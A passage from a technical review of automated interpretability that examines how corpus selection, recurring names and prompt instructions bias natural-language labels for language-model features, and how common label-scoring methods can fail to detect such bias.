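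They also concede that a neuron's strongest activations may all come from one kind of text, in which case even a varied corpus would produce uniform examples. They cannot rule out a milder version of this by counting collections, because a list with 19 news prompts and one code prompt counts as two collections. Their corpus was also small, and a larger one might have given more lopsided lists.

The BERT results suggest that such domination is common. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations across every pair of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten values from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other, so merging the two corpora would have produced a top ten from just one of them. Pooling the texts would therefore often have hidden the illusion that the separate lists revealed.

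Rebalancing the corpus has a limited effect. In the record example, when sport is cut from 20% to 5% of the activating texts, it still accounts for 74% of the examples with activations above 10. Sport has to fall below 2% of the activating texts before it accounts for only half of those examples.

Adding more text of the same kind does not solve the problem either. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a label's measured agreement with a unit can stray from its true agreement. For accuracy on $n$ texts, the error for one candidate label exceeds

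$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 14 percentage points for 100 texts and 1.4 for 10,000. The guarantee assumes that the texts are independent draws from the population to which the label will apply. Ten thousand sports reports therefore give a precise estimate for sports reports and no guarantee about finance. Near-duplicates break the independence assumption as well. Yan and colleagues also measure whether a label is stable by repeatedly resampling the texts, which reveals labels that depend on a few lucky examples. It cannot reveal dependence on a domain if every resample comes from the same narrow collection. Their framework covers SAE features, though their experiments used vision models.

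Which population to sample is a separate decision. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend test data similar to the model's training data. That is a sensible default for describing a model in general, but a hospital or a bank will use the model on a different mix of texts. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) has a separate tier for transfer to new datasets and distant domains in its scheme for evaluating interpretation methods, and notes that researchers often validate methods on only a few very specific examples.

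Even a broad corpus may contain few or no passages that activate a rare feature. Paulo and colleagues found that in an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active on their 10 million tokens of web text, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. In an SAE with 16,000 features for the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. They suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to particular datasets. Some features may also have been inactive because the researchers ran the model on shorter passages than those used to train the SAEs.

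Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, gather evidence without a corpus. They insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the feature. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, labels that began from this evidence scored 88.5% after revision, slightly below the 91.4% for labels that began from Neuronpedia's stored examples. The score is higher when texts that match the label activate the feature and texts that narrowly miss it do not. Longer constructions, such as a comparison with an earlier record, do not fit in so short a template, so the method is better suited to features that respond to particular words.

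### Labelling the same features from web text and from textbooks

Labelling each feature twice, with text from a different corpus each time, is the most direct way to see how a corpus influences labels. *Domain Specific SAEs*, a LessWrong post, describes such an experiment on the model Gemma 2B. Its author trained two small SAEs on college mathematics textbooks. One learned to reconstruct the model's activations directly. The other, the specialised SAE, learned to reconstruct only what a general SAE trained on web text had missed.

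The author and a colleague drew 100 random features from each SAE. For every feature they looked at the top examples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and at the top examples from mathematics texts, and wrote an explanation based on each. They then rated each explanation for how closely it was tied to the subject:

- 0 for no relation to mathematics, such as verbs at the end of a sentence
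- 1 for an association with mathematics among other things, such as the word "dimension"
- 2 for a strong association, such as base cases in proofs by induction

Neither rater knew which SAE a feature came from. Features from the specialised SAE tended to score higher, and a repeat with biology textbooks gave similar results. The raters also marked 22 of 200 features from the specialised SAEs as particularly "nice", compared with 7 from those trained directly.

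These results compare two ways of training an SAE, so they do not establish how much the corpus changed the labels. The paired design suits that question well, though, because a feature that scores 2 from textbooks and 0 from web pages is a good candidate for domain bias. Blinding would be less effective in such a comparison, since a rater can easily recognise a textbook snippet. The scale also measures how mathematical an explanation is, not how well it predicts activations, so a score of 2 could belong to a biased label or to a correct label for a feature that is limited to mathematics. The author calls the scores subjective and the findings tentative, since the work covered one model and a few subjects.

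Individual features show more clearly what a corpus can leave out. In the textbooks, one feature activated on statements of associativity, the rule that $(a+b)+c=a+(b+c)$, but it never activated on the web pages. Another activated on expressions rewritten in factorised form, but did so very rarely on web text. A pipeline that used only web pages would have had no examples from which to label the first feature and very few for the second. A third feature's top textbook examples were sentences of the form "every X is Y". That form is also common outside mathematics, so the textbooks alone cannot show whether the feature's label should mention mathematics.

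## How names and other conspicuous words mislead the explainer

The corpus determines which texts the explainer receives, and the explainer then labels what they have in common. Suppose it receives five examples for the record feature, and three describe Eliud Kipchoge running a marathon in record time. The label "comparisons with an earlier record" fits all five, while "Eliud Kipchoge" fits only three. The explainer may still produce the second label, because a repeated rare name is easier to detect than a type of comparison. That label would be wrong for almost every other text about a record, including most about sport.

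### How a name gets into a label

One source of the risk is the small number of examples. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 snippets per feature, and Kim and colleagues gave one of theirs 20. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses five. If a name occurs in 20% of the texts that activate a feature, it will appear in a majority of five randomly chosen examples about 6% of the time, but in a majority of 20 less than 0.1% of the time. The risk is higher in pipelines that use the strongest examples instead of random ones, because the strongest often come from a single domain. No published study appears to have varied the number of examples and counted the names in the resulting labels, so the size of the effect is conjecture.

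A name that recurs in a feature's examples is good evidence of what the feature responds to only if the examples are independent. Three reports of the same race will all mention the winner, whatever the feature responds to. An explainer that assumes independence will give the name too much weight. If one web passage in 100,000 mentions Kipchoge, the probability that three of five random passages do so is about 1 in 100 trillion, so the explainer should conclude that the feature has something to do with Kipchoge. A phrase such as "for the first time" is far more common, so its repetition is less surprising. Some labels look as if explainers reason this way, but that is conjecture. People may make the same mistake. DECODE outlines recurring word sequences, which include repeated names, in blue to help experts find a pattern.

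The marks around active tokens can draw the explainer toward a name or away from it. If the record feature is active on "broke", the marks should draw the explainer away from Kipchoge, but if it is active on whoever broke the record, they fall on his name. In several known cases, an explainer settled on the wrong word. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, describe a feature that responds to nouns related to television but that the standard pipeline had explained by the preposition "on". A marked word can also be right but insufficient. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would cover all its activations, but also many texts on which it is inactive. These cases show that the error occurs, but nobody seems to have labelled the same features with and without marks to see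 how much the marks contribute.

Finally, the prompt may encourage the explainer to give a specific answer. There is more evidence on this step because researchers have published their prompts and the resulting labels. But the available comparisons change both the instructions and the evidence shown to the explainer, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single instruction.

### The Redbubble label

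*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares three ways of labelling 40 random features from layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the explainer. In the standard method, the explainer received the five text snippets that activated each feature most strongly. In the other two, it received descriptions of the model's activations instead of the snippets. To produce these, the author cut each snippet off at the token where the feature was most active and ran the model's activation at that token through a *natural language autoencoder*, an Anthropic tool that describes activations in plain text. One method gave the explainer the whole description and the other only its last paragraph.

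For feature 62551, the standard method produced a label about "tokens that are part of the word 'Redbubble'" and common function words in instructions for using Redbubble, which prints and sells artists' designs. The label based on translated activations was "E-commerce product listing and selling guide content patterns". The table compares both labels with the examples the author describes.

| Rank | Text | Fits the Redbubble label | Fits the e-commerce label |
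|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Advice on earning money or opening a shop on Redbubble | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | What looks like the FAQ of a shop selling honey | No | Yes |
| 7 | A release note for a software bug fix | No | No |
| 8 | An encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit | No | No |

The five examples that the explainer received included a counterexample, the honey shop, but the explainer still included the name in the label. A more varied selection might therefore not have been enough to keep the name out.

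The case is weaker as an example of domain bias. No obvious concept covers Redbubble, honey, a bug fix and a bandit, so there may be no better label to find. The e-commerce label fits one more example than the other label. The feature may have no single meaning, in which case the explainer gave an incoherent feature a confident label about a brand. The feature was also chosen from those whose two labels differed most, so it can't be used to estimate how often names determine the label.

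Labels written from snippets tended to name concrete things, as in "currency symbols" and "symlink references", whereas those written from translated activations tended to describe form, as in "opening delimiters" and "truncated phrases requiring completion". This is the author's impression from reading the labels, not a count, but it suggests that the same explainer writes more or less specific labels depending on how the evidence is presented.

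Neither style predicted activations well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 120 labels by detection and fuzzing, which test whether a label helps a model recognise activating snippets and tokens. Average scores were close to chance for all three methods. Another test measured whether the labels' sentence embeddings, vectors representing their meaning, were closer to activating texts than to others. On average, they were closer by only 0.01 to 0.02 in cosine similarity, and about 40% of the labels were closer to the non-activating texts.

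The author blames part of this on the split between examples. The explainer saw the five strongest, and the scorer tested the label on those ranked sixth to fifteenth. The author calls this inadequate because labels written from the top of the list cannot describe the weaker activations below it. That explanation seems incomplete. For any feature that is active thousands of times, the fifteenth-strongest example is still near the top, so a label that fails there points to a feature without a clear pattern or to a fault in the scoring, a possibility the author also raises. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the standard pipeline's labels averaged 85% on detection and 79% on fuzzing for 27 features of the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE had about 16,000 features per layer, against 262,000 in the May experiment, and the two studies used different explainers and scorers. With so many differences,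 the near-chance scores cannot be attributed to names.

### A rule that favours the most active token

In June 2026 the same author ran a larger comparison on 500 random transcoder features from Gemma 3 27B and found errors in the opposite direction. One feature is active on a single token, the slash in "coffee/tea", but not on slashes elsewhere. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* protocol labelled it "or". The label's fuzzing score was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The protocol labelled another feature "O", though it is active in discussions of big-O notation, which programmers use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows.

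The author traces both labels to the order of the protocol's instructions. The explainer first looks at the list of most active tokens. If they have something specific in common, or are all versions of the same token, it must answer with that token. It considers the tokens that follow them, the promoted tokens and the full snippets only if this check fails. A list of identical slashes passes the check, so the explainer stops before using the words on either side of the slash, although the snippets contain them.

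The label "Redbubble" adds a subject that the feature does not always need, and the label "or" leaves out a subject that is needed. In both cases, the explainer treated one conspicuous item as the whole answer. A general instruction to avoid specific words would therefore be a poor remedy, because the right label for the slash feature has to mention coffee and tea.

The author's alternative, the Auto-Interpretability Router (AIR), decides which part of the evidence to show before the explainer sees anything. It considers eight candidates:

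- the most active token, the token before it or the token after it
- a short, medium or long window of text around the peak
- the tokens that the feature promotes or those that it suppresses

For each candidate, a sentence embedder turns the feature's ten strongest distinct examples into vectors. AIR then measures how similar the vectors are to each other and to the average vector for all features, and calculates how far each result is from what random sets of examples would give. It rewards similarity among the examples and penalises similarity to the average. Identical slashes are perfectly similar to each other, but slashes are also common in other features' examples. Short windows containing "coffee/tea" are consistent and unusual, so AIR sent those to the explainer. The explainer's label, "coffee or tea, case insensitive", scored 0.9.

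Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote and scored the labels for every protocol. On average, AIR was slightly more accurate than *np_max-act-logits* and used about one-ninth as many tokens. It used one-sixtieth as many as the original token and activation protocol. AIR beat both older protocols with each of the nine embedders tried, so its lead doesn't depend on reporting only the best one. A filtered version scored much higher. It drops features that are best identified by their promoted or suppressed tokens, along with features for which no candidate scores well. One of the latter is active on African history, database documentation, Python code and guides to Venice; *np_max-act-logits* had labelled it "hashtags". Dropping such features may be sensible, since any label for them would mislead, but it raises the average by removing hard cases that the other protocols still had to label.

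AIR failed on the big-O feature. The embedder did not penalise the letter O enough, so the router selected only the most active token, without its context. The explainer received a column of O's and wrote "exclamations of surprise or uncertainty".

AIR favours snippets that are similar to each other and unlike most other text, and snippets that repeat "Redbubble" fit that description. It would therefore probably pass a misleading name to the explainer as readily as it passed on "coffee/tea", but the experiment does not test this. It also does not prove that the instruction to answer with a shared token caused the bad labels, because AIR changed the instructions and the evidence at the same time. Deleting that instruction from the Neuronpedia prompt and relabelling the same 500 features would show whether the instruction was the cause.

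### A prompt that asks for names

Patel and colleagues require their explainer to include in its labels any name, place or other entity that recurs across the examples, "even in a minority of them". Their prompt describes such names as "a signal of specificity, not noise". They also instruct the explainer to look for recurring names outside the marked tokens, and to prefer a specific city or state to a broader category when the promoted tokens consistently point to that place.

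Labels can be too general. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, because it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Another feature had a label about web development instructions, but it responds to code in the programming language Dart. Texts written from the narrower labels did activate these features. This shows that the narrower labels are precise, but not that they are complete, because a text about film titles cannot reveal whether the feature also activates on other kinds of text.

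Readers of a circuit graph also need specific labels. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can first identify Texas and then recall its capital, Austin. If the graph labels the intermediate features "US states", the reader learns that the model represented some state but not whether it was the right one, whereas the label "Texas" shows the intermediate step. The graph explains only one prompt, so it matters little to the reader whether those features would also be active in a report about Oklahoma.

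To label the graph's features, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five examples of each feature from Gemma 2 2B, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. GPT-5 mini then sorted the labelled features into groups, or *supernodes*, that each stand for one concept. They tested the method on 100 prompts about capitals, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. It produced a group for the right state or country on 97 prompts. On two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method failed to group, and on the third it contained none. Suppressing the features in these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their activation raised it, so the groups contain features that Gemma uses for this task.

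The result does not show that the labels would be accurate in other texts. Each test measures only whether features help answer a prompt about Dallas, not whether a feature labelled "Texas" is active on most mentions of Texas and inactive on mentions of other states. The scoring also favours names. Patel and colleagues searched the group names for the state or country and corrected the matches by hand, so a group called "southern US states" would have counted as a miss even if that were the better description of its features.

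The explainer's input also hinted at the answer. It included the prompt about Dallas along with each feature's examples, and the grouping step received the model's three most likely next tokens as well. GPT-5 mini can identify Dallas's state from the prompt alone. Patel and colleagues anticipated this problem and instructed it to name groups from the feature labels and use the prompt only to resolve ambiguity. The method did not invent an intermediate group for the one graph that lacked an intermediate feature, which is mildly reassuring. A stronger check would be to write the labels without showing the prompt and count how many of the 97 groups remain.

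They did score individual labels separately from the capitals task. Given a feature's evidence, a model picked the right label out of ten 80% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Given a label, it identified the feature's texts with 85% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The activating texts in the second test came from each feature's strongest activations and the alternatives came from other features, so a label with too narrow a name can still score well. One of their features, labelled "Dallas (city)", is active mostly on "Dallas" but also, more weakly, on Texas and its counties. The name summarizes the strong activations well but omits some of the weak ones, although the longer description that follows it mentions nearby places.

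The clause about minorities carries the greatest risk. If a feature is active on any US state and Texas makes up 20% of the mentions, Texas will appear at least twice in 26% of random samples of five examples and 93% of samples of 20. More examples normally make a chance repetition matter less, but under this rule they make an unnecessary name more likely. The explainer can limit the damage by writing "US states, often Texas", and the prompt lets it put the name in the longer description instead of the short label. Patel and colleagues varied the number of features, the final clean-up step and the model that scored the groups, but not the rule about names, so its contribution to the 97 successes is unknown. The rule also does not guarantee enough detail, since Patel and colleagues found their labels for arithmetic prompts too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had identified.

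### Features for known and unknown entities

Some features are active on names but don't represent any particular name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can recall facts about the person, place or work in the text. One is active on LeBron James, San Francisco, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the unknown player Wilson Brown, a city called Anthon, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

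They began with basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each, such as a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then ran prompts with a fixed wording and a changing name, and recorded whether each SAE feature was active on the name's last token. For entities of type $t$, a feature's separation score is

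$$s_t = f_t^{\text{known}} - f_t^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players. If it scores only 0.1 for songs, it is probably a feature about sport. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, after discarding any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. For features that detect unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.

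The best features generalised beyond the original lists. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity feature was active more often and the known-entity feature less often. Interventions support the same reading. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost all questions about unknown entities and even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Amplifying the known-entity feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

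The known-entity feature would be very hard to label from its activating examples. If most of them came from basketball reports, an explainer might write "LeBron James" or "NBA players". A mixed list might lead to "famous names", which is closer but still wrong wherever fame and the model's knowledge differ. The snippets don't show which names Gemma 2 2B recognises, and a larger explainer will recognise many that the smaller model does not. To suggest the right label, the evidence would have to include names on which the feature is inactive, preferably with a record of which names the subject model could answer questions about. Ferrando and colleagues had that record because they built their dataset around it. They found the features by comparing activations and did not test automatic labels, so this account of how an explainer would fail is an inference.

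### Replacing the name

A simple experiment can separate these cases. Take an activating text, replace the name and leave everything else as it was. Then keep the name and rewrite the rest. For the record feature, the original might be "Eliud Kipchoge ran the fastest marathon in history". One new version gives the record to another runner, and the other reads "Eliud Kipchoge bought a house near Eldoret". If $a$ is the feature's activation on the original and $\bar a_{\text{name}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ are its average activations over several versions of each kind, the proportions lost are

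$$d_{\text{name}} = 1-\frac{\bar a_{\text{name}}}{a} \qquad d_{\text{rest}} = 1-\frac{\bar a_{\text{rest}}}{a}$$

If the original activation is 10, and it averages 9 after changing the runner and 0.5 after changing the rest, the fractional losses are 0.1 and 0.95. The feature therefore depends on the record, and Kipchoge does not belong in the label.

| Loss when the name changes | Loss when the rest changes | Likely meaning | Suitable label |
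|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The feature responds to the surrounding text | The general concept, without the name |
| High | Low | The feature responds to the name or to a property of it | The name or that property |
| High | High | The feature needs both | The combination, such as "Hates" in film titles |
| Low | Low | Either is enough, or neither matters | Unclear without further tests |

The test needs replacement names that are well known, obscure and invented, as well as names of other kinds of things where the sentence allows it. Someone who only replaced LeBron James with Wilson Brown would see the known-entity feature switch off and conclude that it is about LeBron James, but replacing him with Michael Jordan would leave it on. Other clues to the name, such as "the Kenyan" or the title of a book, have to change along with it.

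To grade a label, a researcher would ask the scorer to predict the outcome for every version and compare the predictions with the activations. For a selling guide in which "Etsy" replaces "Redbubble", the e-commerce label for feature 62551 implies that the feature stays active, while the Redbubble label implies that it does not. The two labels also lead to different predictions for a news item on Redbubble's share price. Running a few dozen such texts through the subject model takes very little compute. Writing them takes most of the effort, and a language model can do that.

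No published study appears to have applied this test to a set of automatic labels. Ferrando and colleagues did the first half of the test on features by changing the name in a fixed sentence. Liu and colleagues' template method also changes a word and keeps the surrounding text the same.

Parkhamchuk and Payne come closer to testing labels. They judged 19 of 50 labels from the standard pipeline inadequate, seven of them because they were too broad or too narrow. They built an agent that writes its own test sentences. One of its tools creates pairs of texts that differ only in the element that the current label names, and another looks for texts that should leave the feature inactive. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", but when the agent tried sentences about music videos, it found that the feature responds to recorded evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne used these tools to improve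 individual labels and give no separate figures for names.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each proposed label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. One feature's original label was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. Their agent found that the main trigger was informal French, which the first explainer had missed. However, all four revised labels still mention technology, and the published results do not show whether the feature is active on informal French about cooking or football, which could be tested by keeping the French phrasing and changing the subject.

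## How labels are scored and why a biased label can score well

Writing special test texts for every label is slow, so most pipelines grade labels on texts they already have. The score therefore depends on the choice of texts as well as on the label. The label "sports records" will score well on any test where all the texts that activate the feature are about sport.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced the oldest method, *simulation*, with their GPT-2 labels. The scorer receives the label and a text, and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes as

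$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the actual activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and bars denote averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations.

Most features are rarely active, so a handful of random texts would contain almost no activations to predict. The usual test therefore combines the five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If the strongest five all come from sport, a finance or climate record can appear only in the random texts. For a feature that is active on one text in 1,000, the chance that the random texts include such a record is at most $1-0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

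Labels that are too broad can score well for the same reason. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has a label covering both 2000 and 2001. The label's precision is 0.5 if the two years are equally common in the test. But if "2001" occurs in one text in 1,000, it will be absent from all five random texts 99.5% of the time, and the label can then score perfectly.

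To test the labels of Bills and colleagues more directly, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 produce 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. They also collected sentences from a corpus that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the active words fit the label. The labels had all scored at least 0.8 in simulation, but their average F1 was 0.56, and F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The narrow range of scores partly explains the weak correlation, but a label scoring 0.95 was still no safer a choice than one scoring 0.8. A high score also did not show that the model used the neuron for the concept. On most tasks, intervening on neurons that Huang and colleagues chose by their labels had about as much effect as intervening on random ones.

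Mixing strong and random texts also rewards a label for identifying the right texts, even if it gives no clue to the right tokens. Chen shows that a prediction that is constant within each text can reach a correlation of up to

$$\eta=\sqrt{1-\frac{W}{T}}$$

where $W$ adds up the squared differences between each token's activation and the average for its own text, and $T$ does the same with the average over all tokens. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this limit averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token simulations averaged 0.160. Reaching the limit requires the true average for every text, which no label supplies. Still, when all the strong texts are about sport, the word "sport" is enough to pick them out.

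### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that separates activating from non-activating texts. In *detection*, the scorer receives the label and five shuffled snippets, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label. To create incorrectly marked examples, EleutherAI marked inactive tokens in activating snippets, while Neuronpedia marked tokens in non-activating snippets.

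Both methods can use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive and negative items:

$$BA=\tfrac12\left(R+1-q\right)$$

In detection, $R$ is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and $q$ is the share of non-activating texts that it wrongly accepts. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Some studies replace balanced accuracy with AUC, which uses the scorer's confidence instead of a yes-or-no answer.

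The two tests catch different mistakes. One label from Paulo and colleagues, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a correctly marked "is", but the label was too vague about context to show which sentences containing "is" would activate the feature.

A label's score also depends on how the scorer interprets its wording. The detection prompt contains a worked example with the label "American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the answer key, a snippet about a tackle and a guard is marked as a match, but one about a defensive end is not. Huang and colleagues had already complained that "specifically" leaves open whether a label covers the general concept or only the narrower one. One scorer could therefore count finance texts as matches for a label such as "comparisons with an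 earlier record, specifically in sport", while another might not.

Detection is a weak test of precision when the non-activating texts are chosen at random. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of texts, and its label fits all of them plus nine times as many others. The label's precision is only 0.10, but it fits just 0.9% of the non-activating texts, so a scorer that applies it perfectly has a balanced accuracy of 0.995. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Random non-activating texts can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because few of them contain the word.

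Oikarinen and colleagues propose two tests for the measures used to score labels. Their Missing Labels Test deletes a random half of the examples that a concept covers, and a sound measure should then give a lower score. Their Extra Labels Test makes the concept too general, which should also lower the score. Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of texts in both sets divided by the number in either). Recall, AUC, and correlation computed on a mixture of top and random texts each failed at least one test.

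A metric that passes these checks can still miss domain bias. The Missing Labels Test removes examples at random, whereas a biased label omits whole domains. If the test texts don't include those domains, the omission cannot lower F1.

### Embeddings and newly written texts

*Embedding scoring* dispenses with a judge. A small model turns the label and each snippet into vectors, and the score is the probability that an activating snippet is closer to the label than a non-activating one:

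$$AUC=\Pr\left[\cos(v_L,v_{x^+})>\cos(v_L,v_{x^-})\right]$$

where $v_L$ is the label's vector, and $x^+$ and $x^-$ are random activating and non-activating snippets. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $50 per 100,000 features, compared with about $600 to $700 for detection or fuzzing with Llama and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also tried *surprisal scoring*, which measures how much more probable a text becomes when the scorer has the label instead of the phrase "Various unrelated sentences".

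The scoring methods that need little compute correlate less with human ratings. When people rated how well 81 labels fit their texts, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embeddings. A label about conjunctions and logical operators scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 with embeddings, because sentences containing "plus" have little else in common with a description of conjunctions. A label that names the subject the texts share should therefore score well with embeddings even if it misses what activates the feature.

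*Generation scoring* works in the opposite direction. A language model writes $n$ texts from the label, and the subject model processes them. The score is the share that activates the feature:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)>\theta]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the feature's highest activation on text $x_i$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. Another version, SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe, subtracts the average activation on unrelated texts from the average on the new ones and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

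Generation tests precision, so it exposes labels that are too broad. Given the label "the word 'stop'", a model will write sentences without the "don't" or "won't" that the feature requires. A narrow label passes easily. Ten new texts about sports records will all activate the record feature, but they don't show whether it also activates on records in finance.

| Method | What the scorer receives | Task | Effect of a label that is too narrow | Effect of a label that is too broad |
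|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random texts | Label and tokens | Predict each activation | Little, unless the top texts include what the label omits | Little |
| Detection | Label and snippets | Accept or reject each snippet | Lower score if the activating texts are varied | Lower score mainly with close negatives |
| Fuzzing | Label and marked snippets | Judge the marked tokens | Lower score if the label omits some active tokens | Lower score if the label also fits wrongly marked tokens |
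| Embedding | Label and snippets as vectors | Rank snippets by similarity | Lower score if the activating texts are varied | Lower score mainly with close negatives |
| Generation | Label only | Write new texts | None | Lower score |

### Three scores for the same label

The texts that activate the record feature are again 60% sport, 25% finance and 15% climate, and its label is "sports records". Interpreted strictly, the label fits no finance or climate text, but a language model is more lenient and will sometimes accept "the highest close since 2007" because it describes a record. Let the scorer accept 95% of the activating texts in sport, 20% in finance and 10% in climate. Its recall over all activating texts is then

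$$R=0.60\times0.95+0.25\times0.20+0.15\times0.10=0.635$$

The table gives the label's balanced accuracy in three detection tests.

| Activating texts | Non-activating texts | Recall | False positives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest, all from sport | Random | 0.95 | 2% | 0.965 |
| A random sample | Random | 0.635 | 2% | 0.81 |
| A random sample | Close negatives | 0.635 | 40% | 0.62 |

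The first score would put the label among the best in most dictionaries. Sampling from all activating texts lowers the score to 0.81, which is still respectable. Paulo and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real labels. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts but missed more of the weaker activations. Testing on only the strongest examples would have hidden this effect.

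Ma and colleagues proposed close negatives in 2025 as a remedy for this weakness of detection, and using them reduces the score to 0.62. One such text might report that a team has "a record of 12 wins and 3 losses", which fits "sports records" but doesn't compare anything with an earlier record. The lower score reflects a real fault in the label, but not the domain bias. If a researcher changed the label to "broken sports records" and false positives fell to 10%, balanced accuracy would rise to 0.77, but the label would still miss 90% of climate records.

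None of the three scores includes that figure. A label with a recall of 0.635 in every domain would score the same in the last two tests. Scoring each domain separately against random negatives separates the two labels. "Sports records" gets a balanced accuracy of 0.965 in sport, 0.59 in finance and 0.54 in climate, while the other label gets 0.81 in all three. These scores should be reported with the recall for each domain, because a balanced accuracy of 0.54 in climate looks less alarming than a recall of 0.10.

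Scoring by domain requires enough texts in each. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature in their comparisons. About 15 of them would be climate texts in this example, and the scorer would accept one or two, which is enough to see a problem if someone sorts the results by subject. Other tests are much smaller. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses four active and four inactive texts per feature and calculates

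$$I=\frac{2r^+r^-}{r^++r^-}$$

where $r^+$ is the share of active texts that match the label and $r^-$ is the share of inactive texts that the judge correctly rejects. This harmonic mean is zero if either share is zero, so a label that fits everything gets no credit. But with only four active texts, there is a 52% chance that none is about climate and a 13% chance that all four are about sport. Averaging over 1,000 features, as the paper does, gives a reasonable comparison of dictionaries, but such small samples say little about any one label.

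*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests labels more thoroughly. It uses up to 50 activating texts from all four quarters of the activation range, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 more on which a similar feature is active. The explainer and the scorer are given different articles, and two language models swap those roles. This reduces several of the errors above, but the paper reports averages over features, which can still hide a domain where many labels fail.

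### FADE's four measures

Puri and colleagues designed FADE because a single score can conceal the reason a label fails. Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $A_c$ is the set of activations on texts that express the concept and $A_n$ is the set on texts that do not, then

$$G_{abs}=\left|\,2\,\frac{\sum_{a_c\in A_c}\sum_{a_n\in A_n}\mathbf 1[a_c>a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|}-1\,\right|$$

The fraction is an AUC, which the formula rescales so that chance gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Clarity uses newly written concept texts. For responsiveness, a language model rates natural texts, some of which activate the feature strongly and others weakly.

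Purity uses the same rated texts but measures average precision:

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each activation threshold $j$, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of concept texts that are above it. This swaps the usual roles of precision and recall for labels, because the activation is the prediction and the concept is the truth. Low purity means many strongly activating texts do not express the concept.

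For faithfulness, the researchers change the feature's activation by several factors while the subject model writes. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs about the concept when the activation is zero, and $R_{max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

$$\frac{\max(R_{max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

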